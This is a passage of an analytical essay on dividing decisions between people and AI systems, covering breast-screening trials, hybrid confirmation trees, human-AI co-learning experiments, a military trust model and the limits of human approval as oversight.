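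TCAS still depends on a pilot to fly the manoeuvre, but the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried since 2014, can fly the aircraft itself. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted by the last moment when recovery is possible, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and returns control. It acts without waiting for approval because a pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn cannot respond to advice. It acts late to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying, and a conscious pilot can override it.

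Few decisions suit this arrangement as well as pulling an aircraft up before it hits the ground. Everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, a brief unnecessary climb usually does little harm, and the pilot regains control within seconds. If a planning tool sent aircraft to the wrong base because a commander took too long to answer, the mistake would be harder to undo.

### Routing scans in breast screening

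Breast screening is less urgent, and most scans show no cancer. In many programmes two radiologists read every scan independently, with a consensus meeting or another reader if needed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that radiologists are in short supply, yet spend much of their time reading hundreds of normal images a week.

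The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. The software gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader. Every 100 scans therefore needed about 110 readings, 45% fewer than the 200 needed if two radiologists read every scan. The trial measured a similar reduction of 44.2%.

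The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its main result, the rate of "interval cancers". These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The table also includes the detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

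| | With AI routing and marking | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase as large as the researchers' 20% limit, but does not show that the procedure reduces interval cancers. There is stronger evidence that screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers, although this held only for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

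MASAI is unusually good evidence that a hospital can give people less of the work without losing accuracy. But the AI both routed the scans and marked them, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the routing. The trial also had no group in which the AI read alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, within the trial's margin, one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did AI alone.

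One weakness of routing by an AI's score is that a cancer the AI misses also gets less human attention. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software version used in MASAI on past scans from a separate group of women. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so MASAI's rule would have sent the other 12.9% to a single reader. It gave the top score to only 45% of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the share for screen-detected cancers to 93.5% but left the share for interval cancers almost unchanged. However, radiologists had also missed the interval cancers, some of which may not have been visible at the time, so an AI that flags 45% of them gives readers a second chance to find cancers they would otherwise have missed.

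### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree uses disagreement, instead of the AI's score, to decide which cases need more attention. As in the earlier skin image example, a second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree. Both people judge without seeing the AI's answer, so nobody has to decide whether to trust it.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice, using 10 existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without AI, and calculated what the tree would have decided.

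The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 0.2 points, for judging whether beer reviews were positive, to 6.6. Some of the original studies had also tested AI advice that came with explanations. Across 16 such comparisons, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. In all three, the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

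These figures come from recombining old answers, and nobody has yet shown the same gain in a hospital or a court with this study's method. A real tiebreaker would know that every case reaching her was disputed, and might take more care or become more hesitant. The comparison also gives the tree an extra person, so part of the gain may come from the second human opinion, which someone with AI advice could also have asked for.

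#### Why advice did not help more

When participants disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

When the AI disagreed with them, people overrode it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right, so an override was only 1.2 times as common when the AI was wrong. To beat the AI alone, that ratio had to be more than three in the worked example. In these datasets about 1.6 would have been enough, because correct opposing advice made up about 21% of all cases and wrong opposing advice about 13%. If the person in the worked example followed advice at these rates, they would get about 812 of the 1,000 decisions right, which is better than 750 alone but far below the AI's 900.

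The tree's tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The tree therefore accepts more of the AI's errors than advised people do, but also more of the AI's correct answers. It gets more disputes right overall because the AI was right in most of them. On these rounded averages, advised people would get about 17.5 of every 34 disputes right and the tree about 21, the same as always accepting the AI's answer.

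Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to distinguish two reasons people use advice poorly. They may have trouble telling right advice from wrong (weak discrimination), or they may tend to accept or reject advice whatever its quality (bias). Both problems held people back, but their relative importance varied by task. With the fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, and people could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more of its advice. In that case, simply telling people to defer would have worked as well as a second reader.

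The 34% and 80% figures are averages over very different tasks. In four of the 10 datasets, no one answered both before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers estimated acceptance by comparing separate groups. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general tendency of people to keep their first answer.

#### How accurate the tree can be

Let *h* now stand for the accuracy of each person and *a* for the accuracy of the AI, and assume that all their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

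- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability *ha*.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability *h*(1 − *a*)*h*.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − *h*)*ah*.

Adding these gives

accuracy = 2*ha* + *h*² − 2*h*²*a*.

In the worked example, *h* is 0.75 and *a* is 0.90. The first situation accounts for 675 of the 1,000 cases, the second for 56.25 and the third for 168.75. The total is 900, the same number the AI gets right alone.

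They tie because the tree is a majority vote of two people and an AI, so it overrules the AI only when both people vote against it. When two people who are each right 75% of the time agree, the odds that they are right are 0.75² to 0.25², or nine to one. The AI's odds of being right are also nine to one, so overruling it neither helps nor harms on average. In general, the tree beats the AI only if the AI's accuracy, *a*, is below *h*²/(*h*² + (1 − *h*)²), where *h* is each person's accuracy. When *h* is 75%, that limit is 90%.

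| AI's accuracy | AI alone, right in 1,000 | Tree, right in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 862.5 |
| 90% | 900 | 900 |
| 95% | 950 | 918.75 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 937.5 |

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the tree gets about 31 fewer decisions right in every 1,000 than the AI would alone. Two people making the same mistake would outvote even a perfect AI in 62.5 of every 1,000 decisions. The tree is therefore most useful while the AI is only somewhat better than the people, and it will make decisions worse if AI keeps improving and the people do not.

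Real data suggest that some tasks may already be past this point. In their earlier paper, Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six.

The tree gets more cases right with a better tiebreaker. In the worked example, an expert who gets 90% of the disputed cases right brings the total to 675 + 270 = 945, compared with the AI's 900. In the data from *Beyond AI advice*, weaker performers gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when the second person was one of the best performers. A hospital could have junior doctors read cases first and keep its few best specialists for the disputed ones.

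Another remedy is to give the judgments unequal weight. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, weighted each judgment by how confident the person or model was. In one test, neuroscientists and language models tried to tell real research summaries from altered ones. The models did better on average, yet adding a human judgment improved every team of models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, adding a human judgment no longer reliably helped. They deliberately used Llama 2 models, which were already behind the best available, because a person may have nothing to add to a vastly superior machine.

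### Objections to dividing decisions in advance

All these arrangements work less well when people and AI make the same mistakes. In a variant of the worked example, both are wrong in 60 cases instead of 25. They then agree correctly in 710 cases and disagree in 230. The tiebreaker never sees the 60 shared errors, because agreement closes the case. If she gets three-quarters of the disputes right, the tree's total is 882.5 correct decisions, which is below the AI's 900. She would have to get nearly 83% of them right to match the AI.

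In five of the six datasets in the earlier paper, people's answers resembled one another's more than they resembled the AI's, so a second person often repeats the first one's mistake. Supporters can reduce this problem by choosing a tiebreaker with different training or extra information, such as the patient's history. They can also send a random sample of agreed cases for review, which would at least show how common shared errors are.

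Staffing is a more practical worry. *Beyond AI advice* reports that the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, although its supplementary table gives 20% for expert colonoscopists. In the worked example, the tree requires 1,300 human judgments instead of 1,000, and a clinic with one doctor on duty may be unable to provide the extra judgments. But the tree saves work where two people already read every case, as in much of breast screening, because 1,000 scans need at least 2,000 readings under the existing rules.

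Some disputes are too urgent for a second person to review. A second pilot, for example, cannot review a dispute that must be settled in 35 seconds. An organisation can still set a time limit, after which the AI's answer stands or the safer action is taken. In the worked example, letting the AI's answer stand does not reduce accuracy on average, because the AI and the tree both get 900 right. In other settings the safer action may be better. If a drug-checking program flags a dose and nobody can resolve the dispute before the next round, the ward might delay the dose, if delay is less dangerous than a mistake. Someone has to work this out beforehand for each kind of decision, and a rule written for normal conditions may fail in unusual ones, such as a night when the phones are down.

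The remaining objection is that nobody may be accountable for the cases an organisation delegates. The tree partly addresses this, because at least one person has independently chosen every final answer without seeing the AI's. Berger and colleagues argue that this guarantees human agency and accountability. "Guarantees" is too strong, since a doctor can give an answer and never have to explain it, but she has at least made her own judgement, which someone clicking "approve" may not have done.

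This reply does not cover cases that the AI decides alone. If the AI refers 200 cases to a doctor and decides 800 itself, no doctor has judged the 800, so it would be unfair to blame whichever doctor was on duty. The people who chose which cases the AI decides would have to be responsible. They can explain what evidence they had, how often they checked it, and who could suspend the arrangement. A hospital that gives most scans one reader instead of two can cite a trial of over 100,000 women, which is a better explanation than many individual doctors could give for a single reading.

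But accountability as defined here requires bearing consequences as well as giving an explanation. A manager who set a threshold three years ago may have changed jobs by the time a patient learns of a missed cancer. Even a well-chosen division of decisions could then leave nobody accountable to the patient, unless the hospital names someone to take over the manager's responsibility and the law or the regulator can hold the hospital to it.

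## The case for people and AI learning together

The manager who set that threshold three years ago relied on evidence about one version of a program and one group of doctors. Since then the company has updated the program, some of the doctors have left, and the others have had three years' practice with it. People who favour co-learning expect any fixed division of decisions to go out of date in this way, and so will any course that teaches people how far to rely on a particular system. They therefore want people and AI to keep practising together.

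In the worked example, a change in either the AI or the person affects how selective the person's overrides need to be. Suppose a person has learned to override the AI in 60% of the cases where only they are right and in 15% of those where only the AI is right. They override four times as often in the first group as in the second, which is above the required ratio of three, and they get about 911 of 1,000 decisions right, compared with 900 for the AI alone. Then an update raises the AI's accuracy to 95%. This leaves fewer errors to catch, so the required ratio rises to more than six. With the same override rates, the person now gets about 937 decisions right, while the AI alone would get 950. If instead the AI stays at 90% and practice raises the person's own accuracy from 75% to 85%, the required ratio falls to about 1.6, and a rule requiring them to defer most of the time would be too strict.

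Supporters of role allocation can answer that a hospital should measure again after each update and reset the threshold. That works if the hospital has enough cases with known outcomes. But the case for co-learning also depends on the claim that partners can discover some of what they need to know about each other only by working together. Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, recommend mutual adaptation when nobody knows the best strategy yet and much about the task is hard to put into words. They give the example of a blind person and a guide dog. The person has to learn when to follow the dog and when to direct it, the dog has to learn what the person is comfortable with, and no manual could specify these things for every pair.

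### What counts as co-learning

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI*, defined co-learning by three goals. Mutual understanding means each partner can anticipate the other and behave as the other expects. Mutual benefit means each makes up for the other's weaknesses, for example by correcting its mistakes. Mutual growth means both keep revising their abilities. At the time, most researchers in the field were trying to make AI systems explainable to people. Huang and colleagues objected that people also have to learn how to teach and correct a system, and that a good match between the two will not last if both keep changing. Their paper was a proposal about creative work such as design and reported no results.

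Van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology, set out what this requires of the machine in *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* (2019). They argued that a machine partner needs a model of the task, of its own role and of what its human partner knows and wants. A planning tool with such a model could detect that an officer has not opened the latest weather report, and show it to her before showing her a plan.

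Co-learning, in which a person and an AI system keep changing in response to each other, is easy to confuse with one-sided training or with software adapting to its user. A dispatcher whose routing program underestimates traffic near a stadium might learn to add ten minutes herself. If the program stays the same, only she has learned. If the program picks up her detours but she works as before, only the program has adapted, as a phone keyboard does. It becomes co-learning when the program's new routes change what she does next, and her new choices change what the program learns. An experiment therefore tests co-learning fully only if both partners can change, and several experiments that use the term do not meet this condition.

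Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), in *Becoming Team Members*, use "co-learning" more narrowly. They call it "co-adaptation" when partners adjust to each other within seconds or hours, perhaps without noticing or keeping the new behaviour. For them, co-learning takes hours to weeks, has improvement as its explicit goal, and produces behaviour that lasts. The partners alternate between adapting and telling each other what has changed, so that they can use it again elsewhere. They acknowledge that their experiment covered only the adapting.

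### Two learners and a pile of rocks

In that experiment, a person and a simulated robot had to free an earthquake victim by clearing rocks and opening a path from one side. The robot could lift and break large rocks, while the person could lift only small ones but could foresee which rocks would fall on the victim. Twenty-four people took part, and the researchers excluded two because of technical problems. Each person played one level five times and then a harder one three times.

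The robot learned during the game, but it could only choose among three preset routines: picking up all rocks, a more passive routine for large rocks, and breaking rocks. For each phase of the task, it kept a score for each routine and lowered it according to how long the phase took and how much harm the victim suffered. All scores started at zero and every result was negative, so untried routines always scored higher than tried ones, and the robot tried all three in the first three runs. After that, it chose the routine with the highest score.

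Van Zoelen and colleagues identified 23 patterns of interaction from recordings, notes and interviews. Five were stable, such as "damage control", in which the person mainly prevents the robot from doing harm. The other 18 were sudden adaptations, often after a surprise. Of the 21 people in the final comparison, eight never adapted to the robot, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting for it, and seven discovered that they could get it to lift or break a rock by waiting on top of the rock. With these seven, the robot started using its large-rock and breaking routines during the first level, whereas with most other people it tended to pick up everything until the second level.

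This looks like the mutual influence that co-learning requires, because what the person had worked out about the robot affected what the robot learned. However, the researchers did not test the difference statistically, and no group played with a robot that could not learn. Strategies varied so much, and some runs got so stuck, that the researchers relied on people's ratings of the collaboration instead of an objective score. The experiment is evidence that two learners can influence each other within eight short rounds, but not that the pair ends up making better decisions.

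### Better understanding, much the same performance

The Dutch group then tried to make the learning deliberate with "learning design patterns", planned exchanges in which one partner teaches the other. *A study into Human AI Co-Learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and van den Bosch) describes one in which the person writes a new rule for the robot and the robot explains how the rule will change its behaviour. *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022) tested such exchanges in a simulated rescue, where someone working with the experimenters secretly played the robot. People who had the exchanges understood the robot better, but the researchers found no effect on how fluently the two worked together or how well the team did.

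Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, replaced the confederate with a program and tested 45 people. Each person searched a damaged village with a robot and carried victims to a command post. The experimenters gave each partner information that the other lacked. The robot had information that a new earthquake was coming, that a doorway gives shelter, and that opening a jammed door takes two. The person knew that mud slows movement and that carrying a badly wounded victim takes two.

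One group had to learn from the robot's behaviour alone. For example, they might see it stop in a doorway and have to guess why. The other group saw the same behaviour, but if they did not respond, the robot explained itself, then gave an instruction, and finally headquarters asked them why the robot might be doing that. This group could also explain things to the robot or give it instructions.

| What people had learned | Behaviour only (22 people) | Behaviour plus planned exchanges (23 people) |
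|---|---|---|
| Noticed that mud slowed the robot | 7 | 15 |
| Could tell when an earthquake was coming | 8 | 18 |
| Knew where the robot would take shelter | 12 | 23 |
| Knew where to take shelter themselves | 9 | 20 |

These are large differences for so small an experiment. But only one measure of performance clearly improved. Earthquakes caught people in the open 8.5 times on average with the planned exchanges and 11.1 times without them. People also walked through mud less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers could not compare the number of victims saved, because every team saved every victim. The planned exchanges also made the work more demanding, with an average rating of 9.7 on a 20-point scale of mental effort, compared with 6.6 without them.

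The robot's instructions to this second group included a request to walk to the nearest doorway before an earthquake. The improvement may therefore come from people following a clear instruction rather than understanding the robot better. The robot's own learning was also simulated. The experimenters had programmed it so that, for instance, jointly carrying one victim activated the knowledge that such victims need two carriers. They therefore tested a way of training the person, which they acknowledge by calling the study a first step towards learning in both directions.

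Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that people may need longer practice before understanding improves their performance, since learning takes effort at first. This is plausible, and an easy task on which every team succeeds leaves little room for improvement. But a hospital or air force that adopted co-learning on this evidence would be relying on a benefit that two experiments mostly failed to find. Understanding how an AI partner works helps a person make a final decision only if it changes which advice they accept.

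The researchers kept the experiment's workload moderate because people under heavy load tend to focus only on their own task and stop noticing their partner. Most participants felt little time pressure. If heavy load does have this effect, people will learn little about the AI during an emergency, so they will have to learn about it beforehand, in exercises.

### Learning by swapping roles

Human teams often practise by "cross-training", in which members swap jobs for a while. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted this for a person and an industrial robot. The person's job was to place screws in three positions, and the robot's was to drill them. There is no single correct order. Some people like to place all the screws before any drilling starts, and others want each screw drilled as soon as it is placed.

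The pair trained in a virtual workshop, in rounds with two halves. In the first half they kept their normal roles, and the program counted what the person did after each robot action, to estimate what they would do next time. In the second half they swapped, so the person drilled. The program then raised the value of every drilling action the person had chosen:

*R*(*s*, *a*) → *R*(*s*, *a*) + *r*,

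where *s* is the arrangement of screws at that moment, *a* is the action the person took, *R* is the value of that action and *r* is a fixed bonus. Meanwhile the robot placed screws in the way it had come to expect from the person, so the person could see what it had learned about them. At the end of the round the program recalculated the best sequence of robot actions from the new estimates and values.

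Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT and compared cross-training with a standard method in which the person always places the screws and marks each robot action as good, neutral or bad. In both groups the robot started with a routine that clearly differed from what the person wanted. Afterwards everyone did the task with a real robot.

After cross-training, the robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions that people wanted, compared with 75% for the group that gave marks. People also trusted it more, rating the statement that it would do the right thing at the right time 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 2.8. The researchers compared how smoothly the pairs worked among the 20 people who wanted to place each screw while the robot drilled the previous one. In the cross-trained pairs, person and robot moved at the same time for an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 in the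 other pairs, and the person waited for 7.2 seconds, compared with 10.2. The paper reports a 41% decrease in waiting, but on these figures it is 29%.

This is better evidence for mutual learning than the rescue experiments provide, because both partners could change and the researchers measured what both did afterwards. But it comes from one easy task. The researchers did not compare how long the teams took to finish, which depended mostly on the strategy each person preferred. They also did not compare cross-training with asking people what they wanted and programming the robot to do it, although every participant had described their preferred method before the training.

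More importantly, the experiment counted a robot action as correct if it matched what the person wanted. That is reasonable for drilling screws, because partners who have to coordinate their movements succeed mostly by being predictable. Nikolaidis and Shah cite earlier research in which human teams whose members thought alike did better than teams whose members had more accurate but less similar ideas of the task. But a person who has learned to think like an AI will catch fewer of its errors when making the final decision on its advice.

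An officer and a planning tool could also swap roles without aiming for agreement. The officer might draft a plan and have the tool check it for faults, then check the tool's plan herself. She would see which faults the tool finds and which it misses. None of these studies tested such an exercise.

Newer trials suggest that how people practise with AI matters. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, found that people who had early guidance on using an AI partner in a game worked with it more robustly than people who learned at their own pace, and tended to score higher. The timing of their AI use mattered most when the stakes were highest. Here again the training was for the person, and the result counts against the idea that time together is enough. Lu, Yan and Huang (2024), in *Do We Learn From Each Other*, studied learning in both directions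 and found that the AI's feedback and the workflow design could harm it. The effects differed with people's "cognitive reflection", roughly their readiness to question a first intuition. A procedure that helps one doctor and her software learn from each other might therefore hold back a colleague.

All of these studies used short or simplified tasks. Kargarnovin and colleagues call for studies that follow teams over time in their real setting, where co-learning would have to be shown to work.

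### A military model of trust and authority

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tried to model the whole process mathematically. They used system dynamics, a method in which an equation describes how fast each quantity, such as trust, rises or falls. Their model has six quantities.

| Quantity | Starting value | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Human expertise, *H* | 0.50 | α₁ × feedback from the AI − β₁*C* |
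| AI competence, *A* | 0.40 | α₂ × feedback from the person − β₂σ |
| Shared awareness of the situation, *S* | 0.25 | γ₁ × exchange of updates − γ₂ × gap in what they observe |
| Trust, *T* | 0.40 | δ₁*PG* − δ₂*EQ* |
| Authority delegated to the AI, *U* | 0.20 | *k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃σ |
| The person's mental workload, *C* | 0.30 | θ₁ × rate of incoming tasks − θ₂(1 − *U*) |

Here σ is the uncertainty of the environment, and the other Greek letters and the *k*s are coefficients that set the strength of each influence. *PG* compares the AI's competence with the person's. The paper doesn't explain *EQ*, but it appears to mean the quality of the AI's explanations.

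Five feedback loops connect these quantities. Two reinforce themselves. Better explanations speed up learning on both sides, and an AI that performs better than expected gains authority, gets more data and improves further. The other three act as brakes. Uncertainty reduces the AI's authority. More authority brings more reviews and more demands for explanation. If the person's workload passes a safety threshold, the model cuts both the AI's authority and the flow of tasks.

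Maathuis and Cools applied the model to an invented case. A military force plans a cyberattack that would disable an enemy's air defences in a coastal city for an hour, but might also cut hospital data links and the systems that control shipping. A person and an AI have an hour to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage, as the law of war requires. Uncertainty is 0.35, and the three authority coefficients are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. Authority therefore starts to change at a rate of

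0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18.

The terms for shared awareness and uncertainty happen to cancel out, so the whole increase comes from trust. If nothing else changed, authority would rise from 0.20 to 0.38 in one unit of time.

In the first half hour of the simulation, expertise, competence and shared awareness rise, and the AI is cautiously given more authority. Trust then collapses too fast for the oversight loop to reduce the AI's authority in an orderly way, so that authority drops abruptly. Because military advantage in the model depends partly on the AI's authority, the advantage turns negative, while expected civilian harm stays high. The attack counts as proportionate for only 44% of the hour, and the planners have to delay it, abandon it or start again.

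Maathuis and Cools assumed the model's starting values and coefficients and tested no people, so this result is not a finding about real teams. Because they publish values for only the three authority coefficients, another researcher could not reproduce the collapse from the paper. They cite the fall in authority under uncertainty, which military doctrine expects, as support for the model, but they built that effect into it.

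Uncertainty also limits the AI's authority less than they describe. They state that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. But if uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the values suggest, then at the starting levels of trust and shared awareness, authority would still rise at maximum uncertainty, at a rate of 0.2675 − 0.25 = 0.0175. It would fall only after trust or shared awareness had dropped. The equation also leaves out the AI's competence, so the system can gain authority without becoming more accurate, as long as the person trusts it more. That is a worrying rule to build into a weapon-planning system if the goal is calibrated reliance.

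Two signs in the published equations look wrong, the first in the equation for trust. If *EQ* is the quality of explanations, subtracting it means that better explanations reduce trust. Yet Maathuis and Cools describe the term as a guard against relying on opaque or poorly justified advice, which would make sense if it measured how *bad* the explanations were. A good explanation can justifiably lower trust by revealing a weak argument, but it would not always do so. Also, if *PG* is the AI's competence minus the person's, it starts at −0.10, and both terms would lower trust from the beginning, though the paper places the collapse later.

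The workload equation has a similar problem. It subtracts 1 − *U*, the share of work that the person still does by hand. When the AI's authority rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the subtracted amount falls from 0.8θ₂ to 0.2θ₂, so delegating work increases the person's workload. Supervising a machine can be tiring, and one of the model's loops includes that effect, but Maathuis and Cools describe this term as the relief that delegation brings. A plus sign would produce that relief. These signs may be misprints, and the program behind the simulation may be correct. If it used the printed signs, some of the collapse could come from them, because good explanations would erode trust and delegation could push the workload over the threshold at which the model takes authority away.

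The model is still a reason to test whether trust may vanish faster than an organisation can hand work back to people. Instructors could make a planning tool fail halfway through an exercise, then measure how long the staff take to stop trusting it, how long they take to resume the work, and how good their decisions are in between.

### When both partners change

An AI that learns from its user can learn the user's mistakes. In cross-training, the program raises the value of whatever the person does in the robot's role, even if it was a bad idea. Suppose the AI in the worked example starts out right in 900 of 1,000 cases and gradually adopts the person's answer in one in five of their 300 disagreements. Because the person is wrong more often than the AI when they disagree, 15 of these 60 changes correct a mistake and 45 introduce one, so the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The two now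 agree in 760 cases instead of 700, so the work probably feels smoother, but the answers they agree on are right only 91% of the time, down from 96%. A manager who measured trust or agreement would think the partnership was improving.

Supporters reply that the AI should learn from results instead of copying its user. The robot in the rock-clearing game did this, since its scores depended on time and on harm to the victim. A routing program could compare the dispatcher's detours with actual journey times before adopting them. This is harder where results arrive late or never, and there it would be safer to let the AI learn how a person likes to see information without changing how it judges the facts. Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that the robot's uncertainty about the person's next action might also help detect changes or mistakes by the operator, because their measure of it differed between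 people who changed their preference during training and those who kept it. But this measure could miss someone who makes the same mistake every time, because that person is predictable.

Continual change also makes earlier tests less informative. The Swedish screening trial is evidence about the version of the software it used. If 50 hospitals let their copies learn from local radiologists, they would soon have 50 different programs, none identical to the one in the trial. Checking each program would also take a lot of work, because even with 1,000 archived cases, a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by almost two percentage points in either direction, which is enough to hide a modest decline.

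Engineers usually handle this by separating learning from use. The hospital collects data the AI might learn from, updates a copy, runs the old and new versions on the same cases, and releases the new one only if it passes. It keeps every version so an inquiry can find out what the software would have recommended on the day of a disputed decision. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the original idea, because the person and the AI no longer adjust to each other as they work. Between releases, the person is training with a fixed system, as in ordinary training.

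An update can also spoil the habits people have practised. When van Zoelen and colleagues introduced the second level of their game, many of the strategies people had worked out with the robot stopped working. Ratings of the collaboration, which had recovered over the fourth and fifth runs, dropped again. They rose over the last two runs, but not by enough to rule out chance. The comparison with a software update is only suggestive, because the task changed rather than the robot's program, and ratings don't measure performance. The danger with an update is that an officer who has learned that her planning tool often picks the wrong sensor for the weather will keep checking the sensors after the company fixes that fault, and may have no time left to notice a new one.

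People who favour co-learning can say that this problem affects a one-off course even more, because nobody on the course expected to learn again. They also have a remedy, which is for the partners to tell each other what has changed, a stage that most of the experiments leave out. An update could come with a list of the old warning signs that no longer apply, and with practice on cases where the old and new versions give different answers. The officer would then spend her time on exactly the habits she has to change, provided her commander withholds the new version until she has done so.

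## The case that human approval is often control in name only

That last step depends on a commander who will hold back a new version until her staff are ready for it. People who distrust human approval doubt that many organisations will accept that delay after buying a system for its speed. They expect the officer to keep signing plans as fast as the tool produces them, and to take the blame when one goes wrong.

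The sceptics' argument starts from when it is fair to hold someone responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a common philosophical view that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the supplier mislabelled the bottle does not meet the first condition, and one who spots the mistake but cannot stop the infusion pump does not meet the second. Sceptics argue that AI often leaves the approver in one or both of these positions, yet she still gets the blame. If the system is opaque, she cannot tell why it chose a particular target or patient. If it is too fast, her veto comes too late, and if it produces too much, she can examine only a little of it.

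The person approving a decision may also have lost some control before any recommendation reaches her. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that a military decision results from a long process, and that adding AI to that process changes the decision. If software has chosen which 10 of 500 reports a commander reads, she can reject the plan they support, but she does not know which plan the other 490 would have supported.

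### How long one reviewer has

Suppose a reviewer works an eight-hour shift without a break, and a proper check takes six minutes.

| Recommendations in the shift | Time for each | Reviewers needed to give each one six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 200 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 2.5 |
| 500 | about 58 seconds | 6.25 |
| 1,000 | about 29 seconds | 12.5 |

Whether 29 seconds is enough depends on what the reviewer has to check. A person can see in two seconds that a photograph shows a school bus, but needs longer to tell whether a patient's history rules out a drug. Overrides also take time. If each one takes six minutes to investigate and write up, 20 overrides take two hours and leave about 22 seconds for each of the other 980 recommendations. A careful reviewer therefore falls behind, and a manager who measures only speed will think she is bad at the job.

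She could instead check 80 properly and approve the other 920 unread. If the AI is right 90% of the time, as in the worked example, the 1,000 recommendations include 100 errors, and a random 80 will contain about eight of them. Even if she catches all eight, she still approves about 92 errors. She would catch more by choosing the cases most likely to be wrong, but the AI would still have made the decision in the other 920, even if the record names her as the decision-maker.

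Habit may weaken her checking too. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the guidance was wrong. He warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". His article is a short policy argument and gives no figures for the effect, so it supports testing reviewers but can't be used to estimate how badly they perform.

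### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that nobody has enough knowledge of and control over some machines to be responsible for what they do. Normally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. But a machine that keeps learning in use may do things that no manual describes. In Matthias's example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's manager gave no command that caused this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the program had changed its own settings since delivery.

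Matthias rejects having an expert verify each output as a way to close the gap. The example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, and the objection is that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That goes too far, since radiologists and software both examined the scans in the Swedish screening trial, and the combination caught more cancers. But it is a good objection where an organisation buys AI because its people are too few or too slow, since the same shortage prevents them from reviewing each output.

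An organisation can narrow the gap by freezing a program and testing it before use. Matthias would answer that a program with a good average can still make a particular error, and the average does not settle who is responsible for that error. However, someone who uses a program knowing that it is wrong in 3% of cases has chosen to accept that risk, and can fairly be required to explain the choice.

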